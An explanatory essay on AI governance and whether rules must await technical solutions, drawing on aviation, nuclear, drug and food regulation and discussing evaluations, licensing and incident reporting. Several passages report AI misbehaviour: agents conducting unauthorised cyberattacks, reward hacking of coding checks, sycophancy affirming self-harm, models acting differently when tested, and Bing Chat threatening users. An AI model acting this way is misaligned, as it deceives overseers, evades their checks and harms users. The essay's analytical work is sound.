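# Whether AI governance must wait for technical solutions, and what it can take from aviation, nuclear, drug and food safety

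## What governance does, and which technical problems are meant

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company practices meant to keep the development and use of artificial intelligence safe and accountable. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers cannot fully explain why a model produces a given output, or reliably predict what it will do in untested situations. Some people conclude that good governance has to wait until developers can do both. Others reply that governments regulated aircraft, nuclear power, medicines and food before scientists had settled how those things fail, and that the rules worked largely by specifying who had to prove what, and to whom. A third group thinks those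 industries are the wrong precedents for AI.

The disagreement has practical stakes because Congress may well write AI rules in 2027, with the science roughly as it stands in December 2026. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human supervision, have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks on real systems. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Three proposals now before Congress would go further and let a new regulator block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues,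 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### What a safety regulator does

A safety regulator sets a standard, such as a limit on the radiation dose a nuclear worker may receive. It requires firms to show evidence that they meet the standard, and it inspects them because they have an incentive to present that evidence favorably. It can stop an activity that looks too dangerous and punish firms that break the rules. It also collects reports of what went wrong and uses them to revise the standard.

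*Mission critical* (2023), a policy briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, gives examples of regulation from several sectors. Drug developers must supply evidence of safety and efficacy before they may sell a product or, in some cases, move to the next phase of development. Banks must monitor transactions for money laundering and face heavy fines if they do not. Every regime in the briefing is based in statute, and none relies on voluntary standards alone. Regulation also requires staff, and in 2022 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had about 670 full-time staff and its Food Standards Agency nearly 3,000.

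These tasks call for different kinds of knowledge. An official who decides how many flights a wing can survive needs a theory of metal fatigue, but an inspector can check whether an airline kept its maintenance records without one.

Lawyers also sort rules by timing. Licences, tests before release and exposure limits act before harm (*ex ante*), while compensation claims, fines, recalls and accident investigations act after it (*ex post*). The two overlap, since fear of a lawsuit changes what a firm does before anyone gets hurt, and a report on one accident can prevent the next. Timing matters here because a rule that acts beforehand relies on a forecast of what the product will do. A rule that acts afterwards can use evidence of what the product did, but by then somebody has already been harmed, and for some of the harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, compensation would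 mean very little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

### Explaining, measuring and controlling a model

"Technical problems" in this debate are the unsolved questions of how to explain what AI systems do, how to measure it, and how to make them do what people intend.

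Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It is needed because developers train models instead of writing out the rules that models follow. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a very large body of data. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the model refused one request and granted another. The field's most ambitious goal, called enumerative safety, is to examine a model's internals thoroughly enough to justify claiming that it will stay safe even in circumstances unlike its training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, treats that goal as attractive but probably unachievable with the techniques of the time.

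An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether a model can find a security hole in software (a capability), or measure how often it misleads a user when doing so would help it finish a task (a propensity). Almost every developer runs evaluations of some kind. They can show that a model is able to give a dangerous answer, but they can't prove that it isn't, because another attempt might succeed where the testers' attempts failed.

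*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of its GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Some models can now also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in tests. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output contained so many remarks about being tested that Apollo did not consider its own results reliable evidence of alignment.

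Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. The word can also cover a model's goals and values, but scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so most alignment research is about behaviour. Alignment is difficult partly because it is hard to state what people intend. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well on some measure, and the measure never quite matches what they want. In one case that Casper and Mindermann describe, a model produced the words "let's hack" and then found ways to pass the automatic checks on its programming work without solving the problems.

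Control is a separate safeguard that does not depend on a system's inclinations. People monitor the system after they have built it and intervene when it misbehaves. If an agent had access to a company's bank account, alignment would keep it from trying to empty the account, and control would stop it if it tried.

These problems depend on one another. Good behaviour in a test is not conclusive evidence of alignment because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains, a misaligned model may behave as its testers expect in order to pass. Verifying alignment therefore requires either a reliable way to inspect the model's internals or a test that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Control is less demanding, because whoever or whatever monitors the model does not have to know its goals, but must still recognise a harmful action in time.

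### Three claims behind one phrase

"Solve the technical problems first" can mean quite different things, and people slide between them.

The most sweeping version is that governments should make no rules for AI until researchers have solved these problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised a similar idea, that regulation must wait because AI is new and complex, and answered that governments already manage uncertainty in other technologies. One rule that does some good today is enough to refute the sweeping version, and candidates are easy to find. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual images of children comparatively mature, and think protection is limited mostly by a lack of standardisation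 and adoption. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for starting with rules about process, which help people identify and study risks and so prepare for later rules about substance.

A narrower claim is that certain rules cannot work until researchers solve a specific problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against approving models based on benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. It compares benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a causal theory of crashes that lets them infer behaviour in untested cases from tested ones, but nobody has such a theory for language models.

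To demonstrate the consequence, Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a published safety benchmark, wrote 20 versions of each that changed the formatting but kept the meaning, and tested 11 models on them. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. These models were fairly small and well behind today's frontier, so the percentages do not transfer to frontier models, but there is no causal theory for frontier models either.

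These researchers still support regulation. They propose mandatory human oversight and audits of real-world outputs where the stakes are high, and warnings or disclaimers to users where they are low. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also supports the narrower claim. It starts from the premise that policymakers often lack the technical tools to carry out what they propose, and it recommends building those tools. On this view, somebody has to work out what each proposal needs.

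The remaining version is that rules can work, in that firms obey them and fewer people get hurt, but will not make the most capable systems safe until the necessary science exists. This view is compatible with a great deal of regulation and has good support. Casper and Mindermann, who consider many incidents preventable, also hold that present science does not adequately cover some severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues describe current risk management techniques as improving but insufficient. Someone who accepts this version will want both rules and research. People can still disagree about how much the rules improve safety and whether they lead anyone to think no more work is needed.

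### Reporting an incident and proving a failure rate

How long a rule has to wait depends on what it requires people to know. Two duties that a legislature might place on the developer of a frontier model illustrate this.

Under an incident-reporting rule, a developer must tell the government within a few days whenever its model causes serious harm or comes close to it. Legislators have to define a serious incident, name an office to receive the reports, and set a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. The developer does not have to know why the model did what it did, and finding out may be the purpose of the report. An incomplete record is still worth having, but reporting does require some technical ability. A company cannot report an intrusion it never noticed, and calculating an incident rate requires a count of uses as well as incidents.

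Under the other duty, the developer must prove before release that the model causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million uses. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need that probability to be 0.05 or less, which for small *p* requires roughly 3/*p* trials. For a rate of one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

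Three million trials is a reasonable number for software, but the arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real use, in the right proportions, and the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. People trying to break a model's safeguards can undermine the first condition because they choose their requests deliberately. According to Casper and Mindermann, one large competition found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial AI systems. The second condition is undermined if the model can tell when it is being tested. A causal theory would let testers reason from the cases they tried to the ones they did not. Until they have one, three million trials without a failure are good evidence about similar trials, but much weaker evidence about what happens after release.

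Someone also has to choose an acceptable level of risk, such as one in a million. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for the statistical certification of AI systems, observes that no major regulatory framework specifies such a level or a mathematical way to verify compliance. Verifying compliance is a technical problem, but choosing the acceptable level is a political decision that no advance in interpretability will settle.

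The same statute can include both sorts of demand. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shown members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce after they happened. The department could block a model only with a forecast that persuaded a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

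### Structural principles

The duty to report incidents is a structural principle, meaning a rule about who must show what to whom, when, and who can stop the activity. Such rules apply to the people around the product and do not require full understanding of the product itself. Regulating those people is sensible because, when a company discovers alarming behaviour in its own model, the danger depends largely on whether staff escalate the finding or play it down. Casper and Mindermann find that audits of this side of AI companies are still uncommon. Structural principles may still require a good deal of technical understanding, however, and the amount differs from one principle to the next.

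The principles at issue here come in four groups, all of them familiar from older industries:

- Approval before release: the maker may not sell or use the product until its evidence satisfies a regulator, as with new medicines.
- Limits and barriers: a regulator caps the activity or requires safeguards around it, which can make sense even when nobody is able to calculate the chance of a disaster.
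- Outside inspection: people who do not answer to the company get to examine its product, its records and its conduct.
- Correction after failure: the company reports what went wrong, investigators establish why, and regulators withdraw the product or change the rules.

Approval probably depends on the science more than other governance tasks do, because an official has to predict from a developer's test results how the model will behave.

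## The case for solving technical problems first

Stanovsky and colleagues think that nobody can yet make such a prediction about a system built with deep learning, the training method behind today's language models. Their paper states the case for solving technical problems first most clearly.

A test before release covers only some of the situations in which a product will be used, so it protects the public only if testers have a causal theory that predicts how the product will behave in the others. The paper gives two examples that rely on such a theory, crash tests and dosing by body weight. If pharmacologists know how weight changes a drug's effect, they can choose a dose for a patient heavier than anyone in the trial. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, because nobody knows which features of a request determine how a model responds. Tests before release therefore cannot assure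 anyone that a model is safe.

Testers cannot try every possible input to a language model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty tokens, about one sentence, can form 50,257^20 different strings, or roughly 10^94, compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe by one estimate.

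Car makers also test only a tiny fraction of possible crashes, but they know which differences matter, so they don't repeat a test for each paint color. Language models can respond differently because of details that should be irrelevant. In the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, Llama 3-8B began to list methods of suicide when the request followed one polite opening sentence, but refused when it followed another with the same meaning and slightly different punctuation. Finding this sensitivity doesn't tell testers which other details they need to vary.

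Stanovsky and colleagues published their paper in January 2025 and revised it that December. They first argued mainly from an invented example and replies to likely critics, then based the revision mainly on the experiment. In both versions, they conclude that a good benchmark result cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release.

### A chatbot that reacts to one word

Suppose a toy chatbot should give an emergency number to anyone in danger and answer everyone else normally. Its safety test has 100 messages, half of them from people in danger, and the test's writer happened to put "help" in all of those and in none of the rest. A chatbot that has learned only to give the number whenever it sees "help" would score 100, the same as one that has learned to recognise danger.

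An official cannot tell the two chatbots apart from their scores. After release, a user writes "I have taken all the tablets" and the second chatbot replies with small talk. When another user asks for help choosing a birthday cake, it gives the emergency number. The score was accurate for the test, but it was a mistake to infer from it how the chatbot would behave elsewhere.

An inspector could not find the second chatbot's rule by reading its weights, which is why Stanovsky and colleagues trace the problem to interpretability. Adding test messages without the word "help" would expose the rule, but a tester would have to think of the rule first. Researchers call such rules shortcuts or artifacts, and have found many cases in which a model did well on a benchmark without being able to do the task it represented.

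Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even a better benchmark, built from realistic conversations, would not solve this, because developers would revise their models until they passed. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer makes 20 revisions, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real revisions are not independent, so the number is only an illustration, but this kind of selection makes a pass weaker evidence of safety with each new attempt. Keeping the questions secret does not reliably prevent this, since researchers have seen the same effect with hidden benchmarks.

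### How much the argument proves

Stanovsky and colleagues distinguish deep learning from other uncertain products, including medicines that doctors prescribe though nobody knows how they work. When a car or a drug harms people, they argue, scientists correct the causal theory and regulators correct the rules. Deep learning has no theory to correct, so they conclude that we cannot be certain about it "to any extent".

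That claim is too strong. A sample of behaviour can be informative without a causal theory if it resembles later use. The formatting experiment relies on this too, since its designers draw general conclusions from a test of behaviour. A safety score that shifts as much as these did can still distinguish a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request from one that refuses half of them. Some of the shift may also come from the grading, since another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all 35,200 answers.

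The remaining argument for solving technical problems first is that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how often a model will fail in conditions unlike the test. How much this matters depends on the harm a failure could do. Officials may not need such a limit for a customer-service chatbot, because its failures will be visible and mostly minor. They do need one for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a single failure could be enough, and anyone seeking that help will look for whatever the testers missed.

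Another objection is that governments manage to regulate people, who are also biased and unpredictable. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that punishment cannot reform an AI system, so fines and lawsuits after the event are inadequate. This reply is weaker than the others, because a court would punish the company, and companies respond to fines. But a company that cannot foresee its model's failures can do little except test more or keep the model away from places where a failure would be expensive.

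### Human approval and warning labels

Stanovsky and colleagues more or less recommend keeping models away from such places. They want regulators to classify uses of AI rather than regulate the models themselves. Where a malfunction would be too grave, as in medical devices or border control, no AI system could act on its own, however well it had scored on benchmarks. A person would have to oversee its suggestions and answer for the outcome. Where society can tolerate a malfunction, as in games or spam filters, the maker would attach a warning and users would decide for themselves. The regulator would decide which uses belong in each category, because that is a value judgement.

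The paper most sceptical about testing ends by recommending a structural principle that a government could make law now. It specifies who may take a decision and who is responsible for it, and an inspector could enforce it without understanding the model's weights.

The recommendation also has technical gaps. Human approval helps only if the reviewer would notice a bad suggestion, and Stanovsky and colleagues call for research into interfaces that keep reviewers from habitually approving or ignoring everything. They model their warnings partly on cigarette packet warnings, and acknowledge that studies disagree about whether cigarette warnings work.

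Classifying by use also fits frontier models rather badly, because the same model may write birthday poems and search software for security holes. The first version of the paper proposes decision trees for models with several uses, but it concentrates on malfunction and mostly sets deliberate misuse aside. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not declare a high-risk use, and an agent that breaks into a computer nobody asked it to touch is acting outside its approved use. To guard against those dangers, a regulator needs some idea of what the model can do, which again requires evaluations.

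### Tools that regulators lack

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* makes a more practical argument, about regulators' tools. It excludes research that directly makes AI systems safer, which is a separate problem. Even if researchers could fully explain how models work, regulators would still not know about a training run that nobody had reported.

A law might apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. To find those models, an agency might ask data centres to report large training runs. The data centres would then have to tell training apart from other work, preferably without looking at what their customers are doing. Customers who want to avoid the law can disguise the work or split it among several accounts and companies. Even if detection were perfect, computing power might be the wrong thing to measure, since a smaller model with well-targeted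 training can outperform a larger one. The law would still cover developers who don't try to evade it, but they may not be the ones the legislature had in mind.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns about licences that depend on safety evaluations before a product reaches the market. Because the evaluations are so unreliable, such a scheme might fail to make products safe and also create a "false sense of security", which could make a weak test worse than no test.

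A made-up example shows when that would be true. Suppose one in ten models submitted for a licence is dangerous, and the test passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. About 2% of the models that pass are dangerous, so a licence gives a buyer useful information. Now suppose developers learn to train for the test, and 90% of the dangerous models pass. Then 9.5% of the models that pass are dangerous, barely below the 10% among all models submitted. The licence looks the same in both cases. In the second, a hospital that skips its own checks because of the licence is worse off than it would have been without the licensing scheme.

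*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this as a signal losing precision: regulators treat a score as information about a model's underlying quality, and the score becomes less informative over time. It attributes this to saturation, contamination and strategic design. A test is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them, and contaminated when its questions have leaked into the training data. Strategic design means that whoever built the test had an interest in the result.

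That last possibility is realistic because, as Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations. Better science would not remove their incentive to prefer tests on which their own models do well, but it would make a bad test easier to spot.

### Whether evaluations measure what they name

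Even an honest test may measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. The benchmark MMLU, for example, uses exam-style questions to assess a model's knowledge and understanding, but it is unclear how far answering them correctly indicates understanding. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few assessed capabilities rigorously.

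Readers can also misinterpret accurate test results. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss OpenAI's claim that its GPT-4 model showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. Even if the exam results are accurate, a government official may conclude that the model reasons like a graduate, which the exam can't establish. Salaudeen and colleagues report that officials and investors already make high-stakes decisions based on interpretations like this, and they want policymakers to demand evidence for the specific claim being made.

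Ecological validity is the extent to which test results carry over to ordinary use. It is especially hard to achieve with agents, because a user can connect an agent to new tools or give it a task that no tester imagined. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes the evaluation of agents as a young field without agreed best practices. Many agent benchmarks lacked an adequate set of held-back questions, so developers could fit their agents to the test. Several agents working together may do things that none of them would do alone, and it is then hard to tell which agent caused the result. Some models can also notice when they are being tested, which makes it even harder to apply the results to ordinary use.

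Researchers can improve evaluations without a full theory of deep learning. One way is to build a small model with a known defect, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, and see whether an evaluation finds it. An evaluation that misses a planted defect is not ready for use in a licensing decision. This method probably works least well where regulators need it most, because researchers can't give a small model a property that only the most capable models have. Another approach is to examine the model's internal workings, but in 2025 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described such evaluations as still largely untested in practice.

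Governments have nonetheless written evaluations into law. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks. The paper calls for benchmarks to be scrutinised as closely as the models. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, including attempts to make them misbehave. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found little technical clarity about how to do this reliably, and no evaluations for some risks. Stanovsky and colleagues read the Act as encouraging the development of benchmarks for high-risk uses without specifying what they should contain.

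European lawmakers thus created some duties before anyone had worked out how to measure compliance. Supporters of the technical-first view can fairly cite this as an example of law preceding the science it needs. It is weaker evidence that the law came too early, because a legal duty can also give companies and standards bodies a reason to develop the missing measurements, depending on who bears the burden of the delay.

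### Four proposals and what they would need

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examines whether four common proposals for regulating AI are feasible in practice. It calls a proposal technically feasible if experts agree on available engineering solutions to carry it out, and institutionally feasible if the government has the capacity to develop and run it. None of the four proposals easily meets both conditions.

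| Proposal | What it requires | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers tell the public about a system's data, design or performance | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to identify the relevant information and verify it |
| Registration | Developers give the government information about a system | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Many filings, evasion, and overlap between agencies |
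| Licensing | Developers need approval before they build or release a system | It is hard to write standards for a model that has no fixed use | Supervision and enforcement |
| Auditing | Auditors check a system against rules or standards | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to identify | Auditors must stay independent of the companies they check |

A law requiring every AI system to explain its decisions would face several technical obstacles. Explanations for the most advanced systems are hard to produce with existing methods, experts disagree about which methods are right, and some methods may make the system less accurate. Better interpretability research might remove the first obstacle, but someone would still have to choose a method and decide whether to accept any loss of accuracy. Fairness also requires a choice, because it has several mathematical definitions that a system cannot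 always satisfy at the same time.

Poor measurement can also lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. In a 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour and received suggestions about how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar suggestions on Wikipedia. They concluded that the additional risk from language models was unclear, and that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more to prevent a biological attack. Their comparison covered the chatbots of 2023, so it provides little evidence about the risk that later models add. How much risk a model adds is still the right question, and answering it requires measuring what people can do with the model that they could not do without it.

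A premature rule could also delay the science. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter brief for policymakers, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warn that licensing could burden people with few resources the most and impede useful safety research. Large companies can afford the lawyers and the tests, but a university group that wants to study a powerful model may not be able to. If the main obstacle to good governance is that too few people understand these systems, a rule that further reduces that number is a serious mistake. A legislature could exempt research from the licence, but it would then have to stop companies from labelling their products as research to avoid the requirement.

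Many of the problems Guha and colleagues describe would remain after a scientific breakthrough, because governments would still lack expert staff. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 took government jobs, and no agency was well placed to audit AI systems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also states that solving every problem on its long list would not solve AI governance, because many of the questions are political, such as which countries have a say in international decisions.

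Neither group recommends that governments wait. Guha and colleagues would begin with reports of harmful AI behaviour, which they expect to need relatively few technical and institutional resources, and would have government oversee private auditors rather than do all the auditing itself. Both measures produce information that later rules will need. Of the proposals they consider, they are most wary of licensing, which also depends most on a valid test.

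The case for solving technical problems first is therefore strong against approval by evaluation, particularly for rare and severe harms, but much weaker against other rules. It also doesn't settle whether a legislature should postpone the approval rule or the model's release until a test can show that the model is safe. Stanovsky and colleagues choose the second option for high-risk uses, where they would not let an AI system act alone until somebody can explain how it works.

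## The case for governing before they are solved

If a legislature postpones an approval rule and does nothing else, companies will go on releasing models, and the public will bear whatever risk the missing test would have measured. People who want governments to act now begin with that default. Their argument has four premises:

1. Waiting is itself a decision, and it has costs.
2. Serious harm may come before the science does.
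3. Some effective rules do not need the science.
4. Rules can produce knowledge that researchers lack.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that some effective rules do not need the science. Without it, the other premises would show only that the situation is dangerous, and a legislature would have nothing useful to enact short of banning the models. The premise about knowledge helps support this one, because a rule that only reveals what companies are doing may already be worth having.

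### What waiting costs

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee why they will need to. Once the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). He did not think this dilemma was insurmountable, and he recommended governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

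Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like Collingridge, they worry that the technology will become entrenched, but they also worry that an ineffective rule will. They recommend no policy, but they explain why delay can be harmful. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Even a model that stays on its developer's computers becomes hard to fix once hospitals, banks and schools rely on it, because repairs disrupt their work.

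Legislation is also slow. A major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force, while the best models improve significantly from month to month. Scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). A government that starts drafting only when the science is ready will usually have to wait years more for the law.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain why acting too late may cause far greater losses than acting too early. When a failure spreads through connected systems, the losses from delay often multiply, while those from early action tend only to add up. Suppose a fault in a popular model affects ten organisations and the number doubles every month. After six months, the fault affects 640. A safeguard costing the developer $1 million a month would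 have cost $6 million by then. They also point out that a remedy can become less useful while officials gather evidence for it. Closing a border does most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and much less once the disease has spread.

The doubling fault is an invented example, and the reasoning applies only to harms that spread. It does not apply to the minor failures of a customer-service chatbot, where waiting does little harm because contract law already applies.

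### Whether the harm will come first

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made an early case for governing AI before its safety problems are solved in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which first circulated in 2023. They did not know whether technical work could solve the main problems in time, and they cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They concluded that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They asserted this without calculating it, and a reader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to accept it. They also asked major companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, so they were not offering rules as a substitute for science.

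Later evidence supports their worry about timing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. More models now recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so in that respect the science has fallen further behind. A breakthrough in interpretability or a long stall in AI progress would defeat the premise. Either could happen, but a government cannot count on one.

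*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, uses the space shuttle Challenger to answer the objection that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings, but it was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each launch would survive nine launches about 5% of the time, so nine successes could barely rule out even that failure rate.

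### Rules that can come first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label now, because people need the information to study the risk.

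*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes 15 goals for rules of this kind, which fall into four groups:

- **A public body:** a national institute that studies AI risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- **Basic facts:** registration of frontier models, a description of each model's intended uses and behaviour, and a record of the computing power its developer uses.
- **Reports on risk:** the developer's own assessment, an independent assessment, a plan to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures and shutdown procedures.
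- **Disclosure and accountability:** access to all these documents, comparison of them in court, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports.

Registration would apply to any model whose cost or computing power exceeded a threshold. Both are poor proxies for danger, as the paper concedes, so the rule would cover some harmless models. Their developers would have to fill in an unnecessary form, but a ban with the same threshold would keep those models off the market.

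The goal on shutdown depends even less on the science. A developer would document whether it has a procedure for shutting down its frontier systems and, if so, what the procedure is. A company without one could comply by saying so, and the government would learn something important without testing a model.

In a lawsuit, a judge could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company with unusually weak precautions would look careless, so each company would have a reason to match the best. This could work even if nobody knows which precautions are sufficient. But if every developer were equally lax, the comparison would not show the judge that their precautions were weak.

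By the paper's count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a national AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper let courts compare documents in this way.

The paper answers two objections from industry. The first is that 15 duties are too burdensome, and the paper replies that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding of them. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, and the paper replies that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is a proper use of evidence. The first reply is weaker, because a legal duty is more burdensome than a promise that a company may abandon, and smaller developers have made fewer promises.

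The benefits of process rules remain unproven. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well current risk management works in practice, partly because so few companies report incidents or monitor their systems. Waiting will not settle whether the rules work, because the rules would require the reports that are now missing.

### Who holds the missing evidence

Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gap. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies have more capable systems than any they offer the public. They also know which safety problems came up during development and choose how much to publish about them.

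Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant announced in February 2023, sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Companies may have a reason not to write such things down. The paper quotes legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it in court. A duty to document risks would remove the advantage of leaving them unrecorded.

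Demanding proof can also serve those who gain from delay. Companies facing regulation over tobacco and fossil fuels promoted biased research, publicised the resulting doubts and then said it was too early to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare these statements with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly by arguing that current evidence did not justify it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science.

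The resemblance proves less than the paper suggests, because tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed. Much of the evidence about the most severe AI harms does not exist yet, and people with nothing to gain from delay can reasonably ask for more. One of the paper's main targets, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. It also favoured a registry and incident reporting, but did not specify the regulators' role. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the law should compel companies to take part. The paper adds that five of the 17 researchers had company affiliations the article did not list, which is a reason to check their argument but not evidence that it is wrong.

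Rules that require reports could still fail to produce knowledge. Companies might disclose as little as possible, the agency might have nobody able to understand the reports, or the government might do nothing with them. Kolt and colleagues note that even with good information, officials still face the hard problem of how to interpret it and whether to act.

### From transparency to binding tests

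One can favour delaying some rules and adopting others at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei explains how the position of Anthropic, the AI company he runs, changed as evidence accumulated.

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act autonomously in dangerous ways, but it did not know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then was likely to impose pointless duties and miss the largest dangers. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, and writes that a company with a rigid list of requirements may well end up devoting 95% of its compliance effort to things that matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical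 incidents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed such laws.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were definite enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation safety agency. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks.

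Amodei's view is conditional, since he accepts that governments should sometimes wait and still wants them to delay some measures. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he would not impose those rules yet. He waited for evidence that the danger was real, but not for a causal theory of how models behave. His tests therefore face the objection from Stanovsky and colleagues that passing them is weak evidence about untested cases. His earlier caution also depended on a warning coming before a disaster, and he now worries that governments are at least a year behind.

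Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. The rules would apply to it too, but it could afford tests that a new competitor might not, and a law close to its existing practice would cost it less than it would cost others. The essay also calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back foreign rivals, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its legislative proposals. As with Bommasani's co-authors, this is a reason to check whether people without the same interest agree.

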